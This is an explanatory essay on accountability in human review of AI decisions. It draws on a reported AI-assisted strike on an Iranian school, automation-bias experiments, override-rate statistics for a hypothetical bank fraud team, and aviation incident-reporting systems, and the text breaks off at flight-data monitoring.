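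US forces had used AI to help pick targets, and the targeting system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. After a US strike on an Iranian school, Admiral Brad Cooper insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

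For the public, "a human decided" works like a record that names only a role. Journalists have since learned a good deal about what went wrong in the Minab school strike. The school building had once been part of a naval base, but The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the two by 2016. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials ignored the targeting software's repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the day or two before the strike. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's unreleased review blames outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.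 These accounts are compatible, since people can be at fault for relying on AI too much.

The public still doesn't know who kept the outdated entry, who dismissed the warnings, who checked the list or who gave the final approval. Investigators may know, since The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that they have interviewed service members. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

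The military may therefore have a full record of names that it isn't sharing, which is much better than having none. It could also tell the public the role of the person who made each choice, and what information they had, without endangering junior analysts by naming them. But somebody has to know the names, because prosecutors need a person to charge, and Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for those responsible to face prosecution where appropriate.

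### What a team's override rate can hide

Records that link decisions to individuals can also help an organisation find a problem before it causes a disaster. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A reviewer who comes to rely on the AI in this way will probably start to override it less often.

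Suppose ten analysts each review 500 of an AI's proposals and together override 10% of them. One analyst, coded as R-0388, overrides only ten proposals.

| | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-0388 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Nine colleagues together | 4,500 | 490 | 10.9% |
| Whole team | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

A role-only log contains only enough information to fill in the bottom row. The team's rate looks normal there because the nine colleagues' rates offset R-0388's.

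With the codes, a manager can work out whether the gap could be luck. At the team's rate of 10%, an analyst with 500 cases would override 50 on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that average by chance, is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7. R-0388 made 10 overrides, about six standard deviations below the average. Chance alone would produce a count that low roughly once in a trillion times. If the colleagues' judgement is sound, R-0388 has let through about 40 proposals that a typical analyst would have stopped.

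The same method is useless with very few cases. A careful analyst who normally overrides 10% of cases has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of overriding nothing in 20 cases, so such a record is weak evidence of carelessness. In a team of ten such analysts, there is a 73% chance that at least one will override nothing in 20 cases. For a given analyst, the probability falls below 1% only after 44 approvals in a row. Large organisations have a related problem, because among 200 equally careful analysts, about four or five will be at least two standard deviations below average by chance.

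The calculation also assumes that the analysts had comparable cases. If R-0388 works nights, when the agent mostly flags blatant fraud, ten overrides may be the right number. Ten may also be right if a supervisor sends the doubtful cases to somebody else, or if R-0388 reviewed a newer and more accurate version of the agent. Assigning cases at random would largely solve this. Otherwise, the manager should compare only cases of the same type and system version. The cases also have to be independent. If 100 of the 500 proposals came from a single fraud ring, R-0388 may have made one judgement and applied it 100 times.

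Even a fair comparison can't show who is right. R-0388 might be the best analyst on the team, and the other nine might be rejecting good proposals because they are too cautious. The manager should have someone else review a sample of the 500 cases before drawing any conclusion about the analyst.

All of this can be done without names, as long as each analyst keeps the same code over time. If the bank gave each analyst a new code every day, R-0388's 500 cases might become 25 sets of 20, with no more than one override in each. An analyst with an average override rate would also have no more than one override on about two days in five, so no single set would stand out.

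## Does being named change how people review?

A code for each analyst lets the bank find a careless one after the damage is done. Managers who want names in the log often hope to prevent the damage, because they expect people to read more carefully when their names are on the result. Psychologists have tested related ideas for decades, and several professions have changed their rules on naming. Accountability usually changes how people decide, but it makes them more careful only under certain conditions, and a name alone meets few of them.

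### When accountability makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) distinguishes between being identifiable, expecting to be evaluated, and having to give reasons. Pritchard's name in the log makes her identifiable. But she will expect to be evaluated only if she believes somebody reads the log, and she will prepare a proper explanation only if somebody might ask for one.

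According to the review, accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when several conditions hold together. The table applies them to Pritchard.

| Condition | At the bank |
|---|---|
| She knows before deciding that she may have to explain herself | Only if the bank regularly asks analysts to explain |
| She doesn't know which answer her audience wants | No, if the head of fraud complains at every meeting about missed fraud |
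| Her audience cares about accuracy | Partly, but it also expects 300 reviews a shift |
| Her audience cares how she reached the decision | Hardly, since three words are enough for the reason field |
| Her audience is well informed | Not if it is a manager who has never worked the queue |
| Her audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Yes |

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the review, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability "virtually always" influences decisions, but not always for the better. He said that only carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias.

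The second condition in the table comes from research on how people cope with an audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model in which people who know their audience's views, and haven't yet taken a position, save effort by adopting those views. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. If they have already taken a position, they look for arguments to justify it.

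The bank could run into this last problem by putting the fields in the wrong order. An analyst who clicks "approve" and then has to type a reason is defending a decision she has already made. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people judging a murder case tended to give too much weight to the evidence they saw first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who learned it only after seeing the evidence did not.

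Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several agencies, and found that accountability could lead them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it wasn't the most accurate. In a later review, Hall (2015) listed research linking accountability to wasted resources, age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

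### Answering for the process or for the result

A person can be accountable for a decision's outcome or for the process they used to make it, including what they checked and which alternatives they considered.

Results alone are a poor guide to how well someone reviews an AI that is usually right. Suppose again that six of the 300 proposals in a shift are wrong. If the bank counts only correct decisions, an analyst who approves everything unread scores 294, while a colleague who reads every case, catches three of the bad freezes and mistakenly rejects four good ones scores 293.

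Judging a single case by its result is even worse. A manager who knows only that Pritchard's freeze was wrong will look for her mistake. If the manager asked how she decided, they would learn about the missing note, a problem the bank can fix.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that stress the benefits of holding people accountable for how they make decisions, but criticises this research for blind spots, especially its neglect of relationships at work. An experienced analyst who has to justify every click may conclude that the bank doesn't trust her judgement. She may also learn to write convincing reasons without doing the checking, and an AI model could write them for her in seconds.

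A bank could avoid some of this by asking for a full explanation in only a few cases, chosen at random before anyone knows how they turned out. The analyst couldn't predict which cases would be chosen, and a bad result couldn't influence the person asking.

### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's advice without checking it, or even though better information contradicts it.

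The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simple flight simulation, which she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

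In six of 100 events, the aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. In six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed any of them.

Overestimating the aid doesn't explain this. The aid gave correct directions 94% of the time and the students' average estimate was only about 82%, yet they still followed it when reliable gauges in front of them disagreed. The aid also raised their overall share of correct responses from about 84% to about 89%, so an organisation that looked only at that figure would conclude that everything was going well.

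Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The study attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to overlooking other information and partly to believing that the machine's judgement was better. Accountability could plausibly help with all three causes.

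The effect was harder to find among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But regardless of what the researchers had told them, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and strategy also double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

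The second finding came from an analysis done after the experiment, so it can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to have the feeling and to check. The first finding is also less discouraging than it looks, because airline pilots already answer for their mistakes and a researcher's instructions may not have added much. A name field might likewise have little effect on a bank analyst whose supervisor already reviews her work.

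If the feeling of responsibility does matter, adding a name field to a log can't create it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, some people felt less responsible because they had only one action to choose from, and they also decided faster. Recording their names wouldn't have given them another option.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This suggests accountability helps most when the machine is often wrong. Many AI agents are now right far more than 80% of the time, so their reviewers get much less practice at catching mistakes.

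### Telling people they are responsible

Many AI policies tell reviewers that the final decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of statement with people choosing job applicants on a dashboard with AI recommendations. One group received only general information about the system, another also learned that the system could make errors, and a third also learned that they were responsible for the decision.

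The warning about errors led people to check more, but the statement about responsibility did not. The researchers had expected both messages to increase checking. The warning may have worked better because it gave people something to look for, while the statement about responsibility only told them what might happen to them afterwards. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this correlation doesn't show that checking improved their choices.

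A second reviewer may not solve the problem either. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight simulation in which two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. An hour of showing analysts some of the agent's past mistakes might therefore help the bank more than requiring a second signature.

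### When an evaluator can see how often people follow the AI

Accountability can also make people worse at using an AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They earned $10, and a human resources specialist's evaluation would guide which 30% of them were offered the job again for $20.

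For one group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time.

| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees reliance on AI |
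|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They accepted fewer recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad, and made more mistakes as a result. It didn't help to tell workers that the specialist knew they all had strong records on the platform.

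The workers seemed to worry that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. When they could choose a trait to highlight in public feedback about their work, the share choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled if the feedback also revealed their use of AI. Their worry was reasonable. When Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, although their pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

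Both groups in this experiment were accountable for accuracy, the kind of accountability that worked in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study. Visibility did harm when it also covered a crude measure of how people worked. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a bank should be careful about what it measures.

The profiles were also anonymous, so a code would not have protected the workers from this effect. This is a problem for the manager who found R-0388 by comparing override rates. Once analysts know about the comparison, R-0388 can reach the team's average by rejecting any 40 more proposals. The manager would do better to re-check a random sample of each analyst's decisions and judge them on how many were right.

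However, the effect might go the other way at the bank. The image-sorting AI was good enough that accepting fewer of its recommendations reduced accuracy. If analysts are approving bad freezes without reading them, some pressure to disagree could help. But it could also lead them to reject good freezes, the outcome the experiment gives the bank most reason to fear.

There is still little experimental evidence on named reviewers of AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) registers a more direct test, which will examine how accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors affects people's reliance on the tool. The experiment is due to run until December 2027.

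### Which mistakes people choose to avoid

From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system check where the ball had landed. If the officials were wrong, the whole stadium saw the correction within seconds. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles matches from before this change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all of them, so the researchers could check even the calls that nobody had challenged.

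The officials' overall accuracy didn't clearly change, but the kind of mistakes they made did. They wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when the ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often when it landed up to 20 millimetres inside it.

The rules of tennis may explain this. A mistaken "in" call is easy to correct, because the challenger normally wins the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start a second argument. Officials seem to have avoided mistaken "out" calls because those would cause them more trouble.

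Pritchard has a similar choice. If she approves a wrong freeze, an angry customer calls the bank the same afternoon, and the log shows that she approved it. If she rejects a correct one, the fraud may surface weeks later, and the bank may record it as a loss without tracing it to anyone. Being named in the log would therefore give her a reason to reject doubtful freezes, whether or not that was best for customers. The bank could reduce this pressure by tracing both kinds of error equally often.

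Tennis is an imperfect comparison for AI review because the machine checked the humans, and spectators could already see who was making the calls. The data also covered whole crews of officials, so the study can't show how any individual reacted. The study still suggests that an organisation should examine false approvals and false rejections separately, because the total number of errors can stay the same while the balance between the two changes.

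Reviewers who fear blame may also follow the AI because it gives them an excuse. Almog and colleagues cite research by Albright, who found that lenient bail recommendations influenced judges even when the information about risk stayed the same. This is consistent with judges using the recommendation to deflect blame if a release went wrong. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist for missing a bleed when an AI had flagged it, which would also give doctors an incentive to follow the AI. A named reviewer may therefore override the AI to look independent, or approve its proposals to look safe, depending on which mistake the people reading the log punish.

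### Auditors who sign their reports

In many countries, an auditor's report on a company's accounts used to carry only the audit firm's name, although a particular partner had led the work. Britain began requiring that partner to sign personally around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that several signs of audit quality improved afterwards. For example, auditors issued more reports with reservations, and companies had smaller abnormal accruals, which are judgement-based parts of reported profit that the company's business doesn't readily explain. Audit fees also rose.

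The United States chose a weaker form of naming, which doesn't require the partner to sign the report personally. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a form they file with the audit regulator, which publishes the name in a searchable database. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with several control groups and found no consistent evidence that the rule changed audit quality or fees.

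Signing their own name may affect people more than being named on a form that somebody else files. The financial crisis may also explain part of the British result, because it gave auditors other reasons to be cautious. In both countries, the firm and its client already knew who had led the audit, so the rules only disclosed the name to outsiders. If Pritchard's supervisor already knows which cases are hers, showing her name to more people at the bank might likewise change little.

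Audit partners also have far more control than most AI reviewers. A partner can assign more staff to a difficult audit, demand missing documents and refuse to approve the accounts. The higher fees in Britain may have paid for some of this extra work. Pritchard can't get more time for a difficult case, so even if signing made partners more thorough, she might be unable to do the same.

### Referees who sign their reviews

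Scientific journals ask referees to assess papers before publication, and traditionally hide the referees' names from the authors. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the *British Medical Journal* that randomly selected which referees would be named to the authors. Naming referees made no important difference to the quality of their reviews, their recommendations or the time they took, but referees who had to be identified were more likely to decline to review.

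*Open peer review* (Walsh, Rooney and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* with somewhat different results. Signed reviews were better and more courteous, and took longer to write. Referees who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. Some referees refused to sign, so the comparison covers only those who were willing.

The extra courtesy is welcome, but the extra recommendations are harder to interpret. Referees might find more merit in a paper because they take more care, or they might not want to offend an author who could later assess their own work. The bank's customers have less power over Pritchard than a senior professor has over a young scientist. But if she reviews an AI agent that her manager championed, her position is closer to the referee's.

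In these trials, the journal's editors knew who the anonymous referees were and could stop using a bad one. The trials therefore compared names seen only by editors with names also seen by authors, and can't show what would happen if nobody knew them. They give some support for keeping names from the people affected by a decision while letting the organisation see them, since the *British Medical Journal* found no loss of quality from doing so.

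Refusals would look different at a company, because referees are usually unpaid volunteers who can decline by email, while an employee may have to accept the work or leave. Experienced analysts might ask to move to another team or send doubtful cases to a supervisor. Surgeons are similarly tempted to avoid risky patients when hospitals publish their results. The bank could check for this by comparing transfers and escalations before and after it adds names to the log.

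### Candour at the Federal Reserve

Some AI oversight takes place in meetings, for example when a panel decides whether an agent may freeze accounts without asking anyone. The closest evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 most of its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their past meetings, and the Fed agreed to start publishing transcripts after a delay of several years. From then on, members knew that outsiders would eventually read what each of them had said.

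*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the Fed decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of their meetings. The public already knew how each member voted, but the transcripts also revealed objections raised by members who then voted with the majority.

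Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the topics and language in the transcripts. They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that people still building a reputation have more to gain or lose from publicity. After the change, newer members appeared to prepare more thoroughly, covering more topics and using more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they debated less and raised a narrower range of topics. The researchers also measured how much members influenced what others talked about, and the results suggested that the benefits of better preparation may have outweighed the loss of open discussion.

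These findings are more relevant to a panel than to someone working alone. Pritchard is deciding alone at 14:39, so there is no discussion to inhibit or transcribe. But a junior engineer on a panel who doubts that the agent is ready may keep quiet if the minutes will name her, because her doubt could look mistaken if the agent then works well for years. She could have more at stake than a speaker at the Federal Reserve, because her manager could read the minutes the next morning.

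The panel could keep a record that falls between a full transcript and nothing. It could ask each member for a written view before the meeting, which would encourage the preparation that Hansen and colleagues observed, and then record the objections raised in discussion without saying who raised them. It could still record how each member voted. A later investigator could then see that the panel knew about a risk, although on a panel of three, readers may be able to guess who raised it.

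## What does aviation show about naming and candour?

The bank's log shows that Pritchard spent at most 96 seconds on the freeze, but only she can explain what she noticed and what she assumed. Aviation depends on similar accounts from pilots and air traffic controllers, who often know of mistakes that nobody else saw. Since the 1970s, several countries have changed who learns the names of people who report such mistakes and whether the authorities can punish them. Reporting rose or fell sharply after some of these changes, though nobody designed them as experiments.

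### How the American system handles names

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's paper *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

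The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but it received few reports. The FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, and *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots' organisations already distrusted the agency. They believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions they had taken part in. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which researches aviation but doesn't punish pilots.

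NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

1. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or anyone else can send a report by post or online. The form has an identity strip for the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
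4. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the story.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

A few people therefore know who the reporter is for a short time, and after that nobody does. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

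Destroying the names means NASA can't tell whether one pilot has reported the same mistake five times. But it can still notice that several people have had trouble in the same place. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, but he was worried about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas without knowing the pilots' names.

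The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Some months fall below 10,000, such as February 2026, with 8,846 reports.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish someone for breaking flying rules, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This protection does little if the FAA can learn about the violation from another source. If a controller notices a pilot flying too low, the FAA can investigate without seeing the pilot's report.

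The FAA therefore also offers to waive the penalty. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

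The returned identity strip provides this proof. (Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.)

Until 1979, a single report could extend the waiver to everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't reported it. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver that year, arguing that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

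John Burton, the congressman who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, examined the blocked cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver only for the person who reported, and only if that person had no previous violation.

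Pilots' representatives had warned that weakening immunity could ruin the system. Reporting has grown enormously since the compromise, so people will evidently report without a promise of complete immunity. But the compromise left NASA's protection of names intact, and Bond's original plan might have had a different result. An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses ran from 1968 to 1971, and the number of reports collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity.

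Who receives the reports also seems to matter. The FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975, but Eisenbraun found that reports rose about tenfold when NASA's programme began. Pilots may have believed the promise only once somebody other than the regulator held their names. However, pilots' organisations also began recommending the system to their members around this time, which could explain part of the rise.

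### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark offers the most useful evidence, because it first weakened the confidentiality of reports and later strengthened it. In 1997 its aviation authority had to disclose the contents of pilots' reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Christensen (2007) recalls in *Learning from Incidents* that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

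Christensen was a director at the authority, so he had access to its figures but also an interest in defending the system that followed. He mentions the contents of the reports but not the reporters' names. Still, colleagues can sometimes work out who was flying from a date and a flight number, just as they can sometimes work out from a rota which fraud analyst was on shift.

Controllers had their own reasons to stay silent. They could face punishment for letting two aircraft come too close together, and by 2000 the industry was worried that many of these events were going unreported. The Danish parliament unanimously passed a law in 2001 that made three changes:

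- **Compulsory reporting.** Anyone who failed to report an event on the authority's list could be fined.
- **Confidentiality.** Reports became exempt from freedom of information requests, and disclosing them became an offence.
- **Freedom from punishment.** Nobody would face prosecution or discipline because of what they reported, as long as they did so within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

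The law also gave people a reason to report events that somebody else was likely to report. If a pilot reported a situation that a controller had caused, the controller was protected only if they reported it too.

The air traffic service, Naviair, wrote to every controller and held briefings on the new system. Controllers asked whether they could trust it, what the reports would be for, and why they should do more paperwork. Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency.

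Pilots also reported more. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that flight reports rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69% of them about flights and 24% about air traffic control.

### Who knows the controller's name

Naviair keeps reports confidential, but not anonymous. The supervisor on duty receives the report and puts it in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains. In serious cases, the investigators collect the radar and voice recordings and interview the controller face to face, so they need to know who it is. They may reveal the name to management on only three grounds:

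1. There is evidence that the controller is no longer competent, so the employer needs to act.
2. The controller was grossly negligent.
3. The controller had misused alcohol or drugs.

On the first ground, Naviair may retrain the controller, limit which positions they work in or withdraw their certification, even if there was no misconduct. Naviair regards these measures as a way to keep flying safe, not as punishment, but a controller who loses their job may still feel punished. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that some controllers feel blamed when they learn what an investigation concluded.

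Naviair's investigators generally stay qualified as working controllers. This gives them credibility with the people they interview and helps them judge whether a decision was reasonable. At the bank, an investigator who has worked the fraud queue would know how little an analyst can check in 96 seconds.

### The Schiphol prosecution

In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned a take-off in poor visibility at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors later brought a criminal case against three controllers, and the court found them not free of blame but didn't punish them. The number of incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by 50%, Moxon reported in the magazine *Flight International*. "We are still suffering because of it," said Eric Kroese, the head of the Dutch air traffic service.

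If the prosecution caused the fall, a public trial was enough to deter controllers from reporting, even without a colleague going to prison. However, the figure comes from an organisation that employed the controllers and wanted fewer prosecutions. Flight International also reported that a EUROCONTROL safety official had not seen a similar fall across Europe, although the agency's central reporting system was still new. The effect may have been limited to the country where the trial took place.

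Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, used 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires to study how prosecutions affect incident reporting. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining the air traffic service. He found that people in some fields had become less willing to report as prosecutors applied criminal law more forcefully. The interviews suggest why incidents went unreported, but they can't show how many did.

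One interviewee, a 28-year-old pilot, imagined a collision that killed the people in the other plane. She said she would honestly tell the police that she hadn't seen it coming, and was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for manslaughter. Some people may be candid only because they don't know the risk. If so, a bank that tells analysts to be open about their mistakes should also tell them who could use their answers.

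### How far the figures can be trusted

The table sets out the main changes.

| Change | What was different | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 | NASA received the reports instead of the regulator | Rose about tenfold |
| Denmark, 1997 | The authority had to disclose the contents of reports | Fell by half between 1996 and 1998 |
| Netherlands, from 2000 | Prosecutors pursued three controllers | Controllers' reports fell by half |
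| Denmark, 2001 | Reporting became compulsory, confidential and free of punishment | Flight reports rose by more than 75% |

The Danish rise is hard to interpret because the law changed three things at once. The new duty to report might alone have produced many of the extra reports. EUROCONTROL warns that Naviair's figures of 980 and 15 can't be compared directly, because the law required controllers to report many kinds of events that had previously been optional. It suggests looking only at cases where aircraft came too close together, which controllers had to report under both systems. Even for those cases, it describes the change as "quite dramatic".

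The fall in reporting after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, since reporting was voluntary throughout and the authority introduced no new punishment. But pilots could already be prosecuted, so they may have worried less about embarrassment than about disclosure helping prosecutors. None of these cases had a comparison group that kept the old rules. Together they make it likely that exposure and punishment discourage reporting, but they can't show how much each contributes.

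EUROCONTROL tells managers to expect unwelcome news from a new reporting system, because it uncovers problems that had existed for years. More reports therefore do not mean that flying has become more dangerous, and an airline that encourages reporting can look less safe than one whose pilots keep quiet. A bank that rewarded managers for low numbers of reported errors would give them a reason to discourage reports.

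Fewer reports don't necessarily mean safer flying either. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 107,879 reports received in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. The pandemic had grounded many flights, so there was much less to report.

Christensen gives a more ambiguous example. Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions (cases where an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be) in 2002. The number rose to 52 in 2003 and then fell every year, to nine in 2006. The authority had started a safety campaign in autumn 2002, so the rise may mean pilots had learned what to report. The later fall could mean that they made fewer mistakes, or that they lost interest in reporting them. Reports of all kinds averaged about 301 a month in 2002 and 308 a month from the start of the system to March 2007. Reporting in general therefore did not collapse, which makes a real improvement more plausible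 but doesn't prove one.

NASA's *ASRS* paper also warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and controllers sent 266. These counts don't show how many mistakes each group made, because there are more pilots than controllers and the two groups have different incentives and other places to report. Two reports were enough to reveal a problem at Las Vegas, but even many more voluntary reports couldn't have established how often it happened.

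### Protections in European law

The European Union wrote many of the same ideas into law in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other workers to report significant safety risks within 72 hours. Organisations must also run a voluntary system for reporting everything else. The sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". The EU lists the regulation as still in force.

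The regulation calls for organisations to protect the identities of the reporter and anyone else the report mentions. Employers should not penalise staff based on the information in a report. Authorities should not bring cases over inadvertent violations that they learned about only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Third parties, such as injured passengers, can still sue for compensation. Someone named in a report can lose protection by intentionally failing to report an event they had a duty to report.

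The protection has two exceptions, which the United Kingdom kept in its own version of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*. One is wilful misconduct, and the other is a serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The same article requires organisations to consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture, the principle that people shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes.

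The regulation's preamble also covers officials who assess reports for the authorities. After an accident, a warning that one of them dismissed may look obvious. The preamble therefore asks member states not to prosecute such an official for a decision that was appropriate given the information available at the time, although national criminal law still applies. Like AI reviewers, these officials decide which warnings deserve action. If the bank judged Pritchard by this standard, it would have to consider what her screen showed, which did not include the branch's note.

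Legal protection may not be enough to make people feel safe reporting, however. Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 captains from European airlines for a 2025 thesis and found that they generally liked the idea of just culture, but that it had yet to reach its full potential for reporting. That sample is too small to represent European pilots.

### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airliners also record data automatically, which can reveal problems that nobody reports. In flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely analyses measurements such as speed, height and engine power from ordinary flights. Software flags unusual events, such as an approach that was too fast.

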